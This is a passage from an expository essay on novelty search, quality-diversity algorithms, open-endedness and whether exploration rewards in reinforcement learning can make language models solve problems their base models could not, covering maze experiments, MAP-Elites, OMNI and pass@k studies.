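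One objection is that the behaviour description makes the task too easy. The robot has to reach a certain position and the description consists of positions, so a search that spreads out over all of them will eventually get there. Lehman and Stanley varied the description to see how much this mattered. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, performance did not decline significantly. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated every robot in a square as identical, the search still worked but took about three times as long (117,107 evaluations). Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when they described each robot only by its fitness, which was its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different parts of the maze looked the same. The search can therefore work with a long or coarse description, but it works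 much less reliably with one that hides the differences on which the solution depends.

The second experiment used a simulated biped, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The behaviour description was the position of its centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The longest single walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps.

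These results show that pursuing a sensible-looking objective can be worse than having none. They are less clear evidence about novelty in general, because here too the description is closely related to the goal. A robot that must keep ending up in new places will eventually have to go further.

### A maze without walls

The third maze in the table is the most relevant to proposals written in words. It lacks two outer walls, so a robot could leave and wander over an endless empty plain. The robot could then score as novel by setting off in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, without learning anything about mazes. In the closed maze, a robot could reach a new place only by getting better at avoiding walls.

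Size alone can't explain the failure, because the search coped with 400-number descriptions. Its success depends on whether being different requires any competence, and in text it usually doesn't. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can write about $10^{470}$ different passages of 100 fragments, and nothing prevents it from writing the meaningless ones. It can also paraphrase an old idea forever. A model rewarded for distance between texts is therefore in the same position as the robot outside the maze. Lehman and Stanley had a similar worry about pattern classification, which lacks the physical limits of a robot task.

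The open maze result doesn't support rewarding progress toward the objective either, since fitness-based search solved the maze in only two of 100 runs. It shows that novelty search depends on constraints that were built into the maze but that the designer of a text-based search would have to provide.

One way to constrain a search for novelty is to set a minimum standard. In minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2010) introduced in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, a candidate must meet some basic requirement before its novelty counts, just as organisms in nature live in very different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) extended the idea by evolving mazes and robots together. It produced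 a wide range of mazes, and robots that could solve them, without a behaviour description or an archive. For written proposals, a test suite or a proof checker could set the standard, though passing it may be the hardest part of the problem rather than a minimum requirement.

### Criticism and replies

Later experiments have largely confirmed that novelty search beats fitness-based search in deceptive mazes. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), fitness-based search took about twice as long as novelty search on the medium maze and never reached the goal on a harder one. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 23 runs, and Sugar Search, the paper's own alternative, solved it in 35. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tests a method that rewards candidates for departing from predicted behaviour. This method needed 76,261 evaluations on a very hard maze,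 compared with 115,600 for novelty search. Distance from the archive, which novelty search rewards, is therefore not the only useful measure of difference, and probably not the best.

A more basic criticism is that the method moves the designer's knowledge from the objective into the behaviour description. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that what novelty search explores and finds depends on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. A bad choice can hurt performance. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) compared two descriptions in a task where a group of robots had to share a resource. Novelty search did consistently well with the simple description, whereas fitness-based evolution failed to produce any viable solution in 10 of 30 runs. Adding features to the description made novelty search significantly worse.

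Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, examined what makes a description good. They note that Lehman and Stanley never precisely defined a stepping stone, and they propose a measure of potential, the probability that a candidate's descendants will reach a given fitness. A good description treats two candidates as the same when their descendants have similar prospects. Separating such candidates makes the search explore the same possibilities twice, while merging candidates with very different prospects may make it discard the one that mattered. Their experiments largely supported this. But they acknowledge that nobody can calculate these probabilities for a realistic problem, and that anyone who could would already know the solution. The analysis can therefore help explain why a description worked, but it is not much help in choosing one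 for a new field.

The theoretical paper *Novelty search* argues that the method eventually behaves like picking behaviours uniformly at random. This is useful because designers can't pick behaviours directly. They can pick controllers at random, but random controllers mostly do the same few things. But if one behaviour in a million solves the problem, uniform sampling still needs about a million attempts on average.

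In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) argues that novelty search, despite claims to the contrary, has an objective at the level of the archive, which is to cover the space while keeping the stored points well apart. In his simulations, a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space stopped reaching new territory within 500 generations and kept filling gaps between existing points. The simplification matters because he measured distance between the candidates' numerical codes, and there was no behaviour to learn. Still, a growing archive does not prove that a search is reaching new territory.

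*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) offers a partial reply. It measured how much of the range of outcomes a candidate's mutated offspring could reach and how evenly they spread across it. In a maze, a robot-arm task and a toy problem, both measures rose and stayed high under novelty search, but fluctuated and stayed lower under fitness or random selection. The candidates that novelty search selects therefore seem to be better starting points for further variety. This supports the part of the stepping-stone argument about reproduction, but doesn't show that the variety is valuable.

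The most practical challenge to this view is about whether to abandon the objective at all. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared six selection rules in six mazes, running each rule 30 times per maze. In one open maze, 99.5% of the space a robot could reach was irrelevant to the goal. The two rules that solved the mazes most often combined novelty and fitness. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives. Giving novelty three-quarters of the weight worked hardly better than using novelty alone. Ignoring the novelty of candidates in the less fit half of the population helped in the less deceptive mazes and hurt in the most deceptive ones.

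So even a misleading objective contains useful information. This fits Lehman and Stanley's position, since they warned against concluding that novelty search is simply better and suggested using an objective to refine what it finds. But it does weaken the stronger claim that the way to achieve an ambitious goal is to abandon it.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Adding novelty and fitness into a single score still makes every candidate compete with every other, so a promising new type of design can lose to a familiar one only because it has not yet been refined. Quality-diversity search avoids this by making candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes the aim as finding as many kinds of behaviour as possible, each represented by the best available example.

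The simplest version is MAP-Elites, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The user chooses a few features and divides each into ranges to form a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a modified copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's features and score. The algorithm keeps the copy if the cell matching its features is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, and discards it otherwise.

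The footbridge firm could sort its designs by thickness and by whether the deck is flat or folded:

| | Flat deck | Folded deck |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thick | 0.60 (the beam) | 0.45 |
| Thin | 0.30 | 0.40 (the shell) |

Suppose the algorithm picks the shell and changes the angle of its folds, and the new design scores 0.46. It replaces the old shell, even though the beam still scores much higher. A new thick, flat design that scores 0.55 is discarded because the beam already occupies that cell with a higher score. Then the algorithm makes a thicker copy of the improved shell. The copy scores 0.62, lands in the thick, folded cell, and becomes the best design in the grid.

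Mouret and Clune found such moves between cells in practice. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina and sorted them into a grid by connection cost and modularity. Most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells, but their longer lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. In 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and filled it with better networks. Its single best network was also better on average, even though the ordinary algorithm was searching only for the best network. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary, but the results are direct evidence that low-scoring types can be worth keeping.

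The grid also helps the firm by stopping a scorer's bias against a whole category of design from removing that category. Suppose the scorer marks down every shell by 0.25 because there are few precedents. The ranking of shells against beams is then wrong, but the ranking among shells is unaffected, so the grid still holds the best shell found. The firm gets a short list with one design of each kind and can test the shell properly, even though MAP-Elites doesn't correct the scorer.

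The user still has to choose the features, and can't choose many. Ten features with ten ranges each would need ten billion cells. *Quality Diversity* adds that the differences people care about often have nothing to do with quality. Sorting walking robots by their number of legs produces an interesting collection, but looking for new numbers of legs doesn't lead to better walking. In difficult mazes, some descriptions made the best solutions unreachable, and searching with several descriptions at once fixed this. Go-Explore's archive of Atari situations works similarly and was just as sensitive to the choice of features, since its score jumped when they were hand-picked. Evolutionary program search with language models has since adopted archives too.

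### Novel and learnable

Novelty search and MAP-Elites require someone to specify in advance how candidates can differ. A system that kept inventing would eventually need new ways for candidates to differ. Researchers call such a system open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable.

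The system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ over time. The observer has a statistical model that learns from them, and $\ell(t, T)$ is its error in predicting the artifact $X_T$ when it has seen only those up to time $t$. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

so that an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something less predictable further on. It is learnable if

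$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a later artifact easier to predict.

The two conditions together exclude noise. An observer watching static on a television soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. From then on, its expected error is the same for every future picture, so the novelty condition fails. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, the observer keeps being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help it predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails. A sparseness score does not exclude noise in this way. If the behaviour description were the brightness of every dot, each picture of static would be far from all the others and would score well.

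Whether a system qualifies depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a series of aircraft designs. A mouse would find them new but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them new and could learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them but find nothing new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a 3D world with 25 billion task variants, produced new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

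AlphaGo qualifies within the game of Go, because its moves surprised experts and people improved by studying them. So does POET, which evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them and moves agents between terrains. Some of its agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training on those terrains could not solve, which is further evidence that stepping stones help. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a language model trained on a fixed dataset does not qualify for an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually runs out of things to learn. They say a model might qualify if it recombined ideas from its context and some external check picked out the valid ones. A system that fails the test could still make a major discovery, because a single discovery doesn't require the endless novelty in the definition.

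The definition is better for ruling things out than for guiding a search. It applies to a whole sequence, so it can't rate a single proposal, and no finite observation can show that novelty will never stop. It also doesn't measure value, which Hughes and colleagues leave to the observer's choice of error measure, since that determines which features count. They consider human observers the most important, partly for safety, because people would find it hard to oversee a system whose products they could no longer understand.

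### Language models as judges of what is interesting

If interest depends on the observer, a search needs an observer that can make thousands of judgments. An early paper, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), noted that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and proposed combining it with a human user who guides the evolution. But people are slow, and in *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune used a language model instead.

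The noisy-television problem had made rewards for learning progress attractive, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these can favour tasks that are learnable but pointless. A household robot could go on forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways, and its success rate would improve each time. Formulas for novelty or interest have a similar problem, because a system that optimises one tends to find trivial ways to score well. They argue that language models have learned a sense of what people find interesting from the enormous amount people have written about it.

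OMNI first weights each task according to the recent change in the agent's success rate. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to identify which of the others would be interestingly different. OMNI multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001. The agent trains on tasks in proportion to their final weights.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with the survival element removed. It had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a larger number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, learning progress alone would give the interesting tasks $15/105$, or 14%, of the training. If the language model also sorted the tasks correctly, the interesting tasks' share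 would rise to $15/(15 + 0.09)$, or 99.4%. In Crafter and two other environments, OMNI did better than either learning progress alone or choosing tasks at random.

The result shows that a language model can detect repetition that a learning-progress measure misses, and the Crafter test used GPT-3, which is very weak by current standards. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number in the interesting ones, so they were easy to identify. A stepping stone that looks unpromising is much harder to recognise. By Stanley and Lehman's account, the vacuum tube would have seemed irrelevant to someone interested in computing. A model that learned what counts as interesting from a field's existing writing may overlook the same ideas the field does.

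*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes new tasks as computer code, using a few related earlier tasks as inspiration. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a language model decides whether the new one is interestingly different from them. The paper compares this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. The method has the same structure as novelty search, except that the model's judgement replaces the average distance to the nearest neighbours. This helps with the problem of the missing walls, because the judge can reject a paraphrase or a meaningless string that a distance measure would reward. However, the quality of the search is now limited by the quality of the model's judgement.

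### An agent that sets its own goals

CARL, from Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, gets its variety from goals instead of from a reward for being different. It is an autotelic agent, meaning one that generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. It works in Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, every cell changes according to

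$$X_{t+dt} = \left[ X_t + dt \cdot \varphi(K * X_t) \right]_0^1,$$

where $K * X_t$ is a weighted sum of the values around the cell, $\varphi$ turns that sum into growth or decay, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. Some settings produce solitons, compact patterns that hold together and may glide across the grid like simple organisms. They are hard to find by trial and error. A random patch on an empty grid usually disappears within a few steps, and the same kind of disturbance to an existing soliton may turn it, destroy it or change it into another stable form.

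At the start of each episode, CARL samples a goal that determines its reward. At every step, it observes the grid and raises or lowers the values of a few cells. Earlier methods mostly set only the starting conditions, whereas CARL can intervene throughout. It found stable solitons across a wide range of Lenia's rules, at a higher rate than simpler hand-designed strategies. It also learned to steer existing solitons with few interventions, and people could guide solitons through a maze by giving it directions.

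Cvjetko and colleagues report that the agents also worked out of distribution, which here means under conditions not used in training, including new rules. This result concerns how well a skill transfers and doesn't establish that the solitons were new to people who study Lenia. As in the Atari games, each result is also easy to check.

CARL nevertheless suggests a way to reconcile objectives with Stanley and Lehman's criticism of them. Each of its goals is a small objective that lasts for one episode, so a misleading one wastes little time, and what the agent learns from one goal can help with the next. The range of goals shapes what the agent explores, as the behaviour description did in novelty search. CARL's designers supplied the system that generates these goals, and an agent in a less confined world would have to find worthwhile goals for itself.

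## The view that a bonus cannot add what the model lacks

Novelty search can select only from the candidates that mutation produces. When a language model writes the candidates, the base model determines which ones are available, and sceptics think this limits the search no matter what it rewards.

### Why zero stays zero

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the distribution $\pi$ over outputs $y$ that maximises

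$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, including any bonus, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising this expression is equivalent to getting as close as possible to the distribution

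$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal new probability of an output is therefore its old probability times a factor that depends on the reward. If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too, whatever the bonus. This is the support argument, named after the set of outputs to which a model gives more than zero probability. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, define a model's capacity to answer a question as a non-zero probability of the correct answer, and conclude that this kind of training can't create a capacity that the base model lacks.

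The algebra is correct, but almost no text has a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's last step gives every word fragment a positive probability, so every finite text has one as well. Some sampling settings cut off the least likely fragments, but users can turn those settings off. By Lv and colleagues' definition, base models therefore already have the capacity to write every proof that fits within their output limit, including proofs nobody has found, and the obstacle is that some of these proofs are extremely improbable.

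A bonus can greatly increase a small probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 1 multiplies an output's weight relative to outputs without the bonus by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If only one output gets the bonus and its probability was one in a million, its new probability is about 2%. An output that started at one in $10^{30}$ would still be too rare for anyone to see. A bonus of 7 would make even that output the most likely result, but anyone who could assign a bonus to that specific output would already have found it.

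A novelty reward has to go to everything unusual. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are unusual, and one of these is the good proposal, which has a probability of one in a million. If an equal bonus for all unusual outputs raises their share to more than 99%, the good proposal's probability rises to about one in 10,000. A larger bonus would barely help, because the good proposal would still be only one in 10,000 of the unusual outputs. Improving on that requires a reward that is higher for good unusual outputs than for bad ones.

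Some bonuses don't achieve even this much. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) studies training in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Earlier methods added a bonus meant to raise that model's scores for untried answers. Li and colleagues prove that, under the KL penalty above, training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. Under some other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the base model already gives often. Their own version favours rarely sampled answers and generally worked better in their tests, so the problem is with particular formulas.

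### When every attempt fails

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end up if it could take every possible output into account. In practice, the model learns only from the outputs it samples. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples $G$ answers to the same question and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

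$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out what happens when all the answers are wrong. Every $r_i$ is 0, so every $\hat{A}_i$ is 0, and the reward teaches the model nothing from that question. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering correctly and $G = 8$, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer.

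A novelty reward would give the wrong answers different scores, so the model would learn something from the group, but only which wrong answers were less usual. The reward doesn't lead the model to a correct answer, though the model might eventually reach one, just as a robot outside the maze might eventually wander back in.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the most rigorous version of this argument. They define the base model's coverage as

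$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\, y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the question. This is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model before getting a good one by chance. Up to a constant factor, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least

$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \right\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is 22,000 again. Halving $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the base model, raises it to about 485 million.

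In this framework, deliberate exploration can keep the number of answers that someone has to check low even when coverage is poor, but it can't remove the work of generating them. The footbridge firm would still benefit, because testing a design costs it much more than drawing one. The proof covers a simplified case, similar to training only a language model's last layer, so it doesn't rule out better results from deeper changes to a model.

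### Differences that the features miss

A novelty reward also needs features for comparing outputs, and it ignores any difference that those features don't capture. The footbridge firm sorted its designs by thickness and folding, so a new material would not make a thin folded shell count as novel. This limits the search for unconventional proposals, because the most unconventional ones may differ in a way that nobody thought to record.

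Extra features can make novelty search worse, as they did for the robots that shared a resource, so recording everything isn't a solution. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) tested two novelty-based methods with a description that contained the entire final state of the simulation. With that description, both methods covered less of what mattered for the task, such as the positions in a maze.

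Designers can avoid choosing the features by hand. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) uses a learned description of behaviour. The *Curiosity* paper includes a method that needs no such description and explored well on every task it was tested on. For written proposals, the features could come from a language model's internal representations. But those representations reflect the text the model learned from, so an original idea in familiar wording might look ordinary.

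The measurement argument limits what a novelty reward can target, but a search can also find things the reward doesn't target. It could still produce the shell in a new material by chance, and a good test would show its value.

### The finding that opened the dispute

These arguments became prominent after April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem has a probability $p$ of being correct, then

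$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A problem that a model gets right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ therefore shows which problems a model can solve, even if it usually fails on them.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers to each problem. They ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO on olympiad-level problems and measured it along the way:

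| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

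With hundreds of attempts, a model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also less of a concern in programming, because it is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

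The base model's lead was sometimes tiny or absent. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the new problems at $k = 256$, against the base model's 69.1%. It is more accurate to describe these three as no wider than the base model than as narrower.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's, so a small model can learn to solve more problems. Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning, and average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Both results fit the sceptics' view, since the help came from outside the model.

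However, none of the six algorithms rewarded novelty, though some later experiments have. Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration might explain their results. In their checks, making the trained model's output as random as the base model's didn't close the gap at large $k$, and sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped only slightly.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Wu and colleagues sampled thousands of answers per question and found that one heavily trained model had gained the ability to solve 48 questions and lost the ability to solve 175. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points and found that newly solved problems minus newly lost ones added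 at most 2.1 points to pass@1 on any test set. Much of the remaining improvement came from finishing within the length limit or making fewer mistakes on problems the model could already solve.

### Why training can lose solutions

Suppose a model uses each of two strategies half the time. One always solves 70% of the problems, and the other always solves the remaining 30%. Pass@1 is 50%, and pass@10 is 99.9%. If training shifts the model to using the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@10 falls to about 90% because the model now rarely tries the second strategy.

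*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is instead at least as good as the others on every problem, it can replace them without lowering the success rate on any problem.

Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, and the dispute is about whether training can add to that list. The theorem explains how a model loses solutions, and it doesn't rule out that a diversity bonus could prevent avoidable losses.

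### Two ways round the sampling argument

A model that never solves a hard problem can still learn from easier ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could already perform individual text transformations, such as $f$ and $g$. Reinforcement learning taught it to compute combinations $g(f(x))$ that it hadn't seen, and the skill extended to chains of more than two transformations. Training the model to predict the same data word by word did not have this effect.

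Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. The model saw simple rewriting rules, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer led it to combine these rules into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on only the easier levels, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

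This is strong evidence against the idea that training can only repeat what the base model visibly does. But the base model did supply the component skills, and models don't automatically combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that a model trained on number puzzles could use solution structures it had not seen, but was still unreliable on some.

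Feedback from an environment can help before any attempt fully succeeds. In the earlier example of a proof that needs twenty right choices, a verifier that checks each step would cut the expected number of tries from about a million to about 40, or two per step. In a related result, Foster and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, the computation needed to explore step by step depends on how well the base model covers single steps instead of whole answers.

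In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) show how partial feedback can work. They invented a programming language for a family of puzzles, and their base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Rewarding the model only when its program passed every test made no progress. They then tried rewarding it for the share of tests passed before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

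Partial credit worked here because it wasn't deceptive. The trained models also did poorly on related problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, and finding such approaches is the kind of novelty people most want from exploration.

An environment can also supply facts. The base model's probabilities depend on the text in its context, so a design that was very unlikely at first may become likely once the model reads the results of a failed test. An exploration incentive might help by leading the model to choose more informative tests.

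### What would refute the view

If capacity means any probability above zero, no experiment can refute the sceptics. The testable claim is that a bonus never lets a model find solutions that were practically unreachable without it. A fair test would use problems with a reliable verifier and compare the base model, the same model trained without a bonus, and the same model trained with one. The claim would be false if, in repeated runs and without hints from a stronger model, the model trained with the bonus solved some problems within a few attempts and the other two did not.

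All three would need the same total number of samples, including those drawn during training. Even after 1,024 straight failures, the 95% confidence interval includes success rates of up to 0.3%. Sun and colleagues' default settings produce 768 programs per training step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so a base model that gets 128 attempts at each problem has had far fewer chances to find a solution by luck.

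Apparent gains need checking too. Yang sampled again or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed the gain on only 3.5% of them.

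## The view that varied attempts and a reliable test are enough

If a model writes a good proposal once in 10,000 attempts, someone who runs 30,000 attempts and has a reliable test will probably find one. On this view, the generator only has to produce varied proposals for the test to select from, so there is no need to reward novelty. Richard Sutton argued for this view in a 2026 speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery". The idea predates AI research on the subject, since the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that human creativity works by "blind variation and selective retention".

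### Novel or good

Sutton argues that generators trained only on examples never produce output that is both good and novel, because their good outputs come from following the training data and their novel ones come from departing from it by chance. The Decoder reports that he illustrated this with an old joke about a paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. Systems that try things and keep what works can produce output that is both, and he includes AlphaGo and the programming tool Claude Code among them. His criticism therefore applies to models that don't evaluate their output as they run, but not to a language model connected to a proof checker.

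A draw can be random and still be shaped by data, so the claim that outputs are never both new and good relies on a false choice. Suppose the footbridge firm's records cover 100 kinds of deck and 100 kinds of support, but only 500 of the 10,000 possible pairs. A generator that has learned both lists and picks one item from each at random will propose a pair missing from the records 95% of the time. If 2% of the missing pairs make good bridges, roughly one proposal in 50 will be both new to the records and good.

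A mathematical result also counts against the strong claim. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, which is one of a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, everything it outputs is both valid and unseen (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024). Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of languages.

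Suppose the hidden set is all the multiples of some whole number, and the learner has seen 12 and 18. It can safely output 24 and 30 without knowing whether the set is the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, because any such set that contains 12 and 18 also contains every multiple of 6. But if it is the multiples of 3, the learner has so far left out 15 and 21. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also achieves validity by giving up breadth, and the unusual cases it leaves out may be the ones a researcher wants. Validity is also a low standard. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives the example of a model that keeps producing valid Python programs, which needn't be useful.

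In another reply to Sutton, the machine-learning researcher François Fleuret argued in 2026 that models learn from the writing of people who had new ideas, and so learn the distribution of such people. If so, imitating them well would include imitating how they innovate. Some evidence suggests that a model can surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that sampling at low temperature, which favours the model's most probable moves, can produce this improvement. If 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make various mistakes, a model that always plays the most common move gets that position right every time.

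This supports Fleuret only in part, because the model improves by dropping unusual moves. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill selection, which means relying on the right expert for each question, and skill generalization, which means going beyond what any single expert knew. Only skill generalization resembles a new idea. They studied these effects with simulated experts and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

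These replies don't refute Sutton's more modest claim that a generator can't tell on its own which of its new ideas are good, and that claim doesn't require variation to be purely random. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness and how much the person already knew about that usefulness, so blindness is a matter of degree. The firm's next beam bridge is hardly blind, while the folded shell is largely blind even if an engineer had sensible reasons for drawing it. The firm needs a test to the extent that it doesn't already know whether a design will be useful.

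Variety can also come from methods that don't reward a candidate for being different. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) attached a meaningless random prefix to each training example and then prompted the model with new prefixes. Its best results with transformers, the standard type of language model, came from training with these prefixes. Sutton proposes occasionally resetting a network's less-used units to small random values so that it keeps its ability to learn.

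### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of producing the good proposal, the number of attempts $n$ needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.0001$, that is about 30,000 attempts, which cost $300 at one cent each, including the test. For $p = 10^{-12}$, it is 3 trillion attempts, which cost $30 billion. Testing can cost more than generation. If the firm had to build a $1,000 scale model of every candidate, even the 30,000 attempts would cost $30 million.

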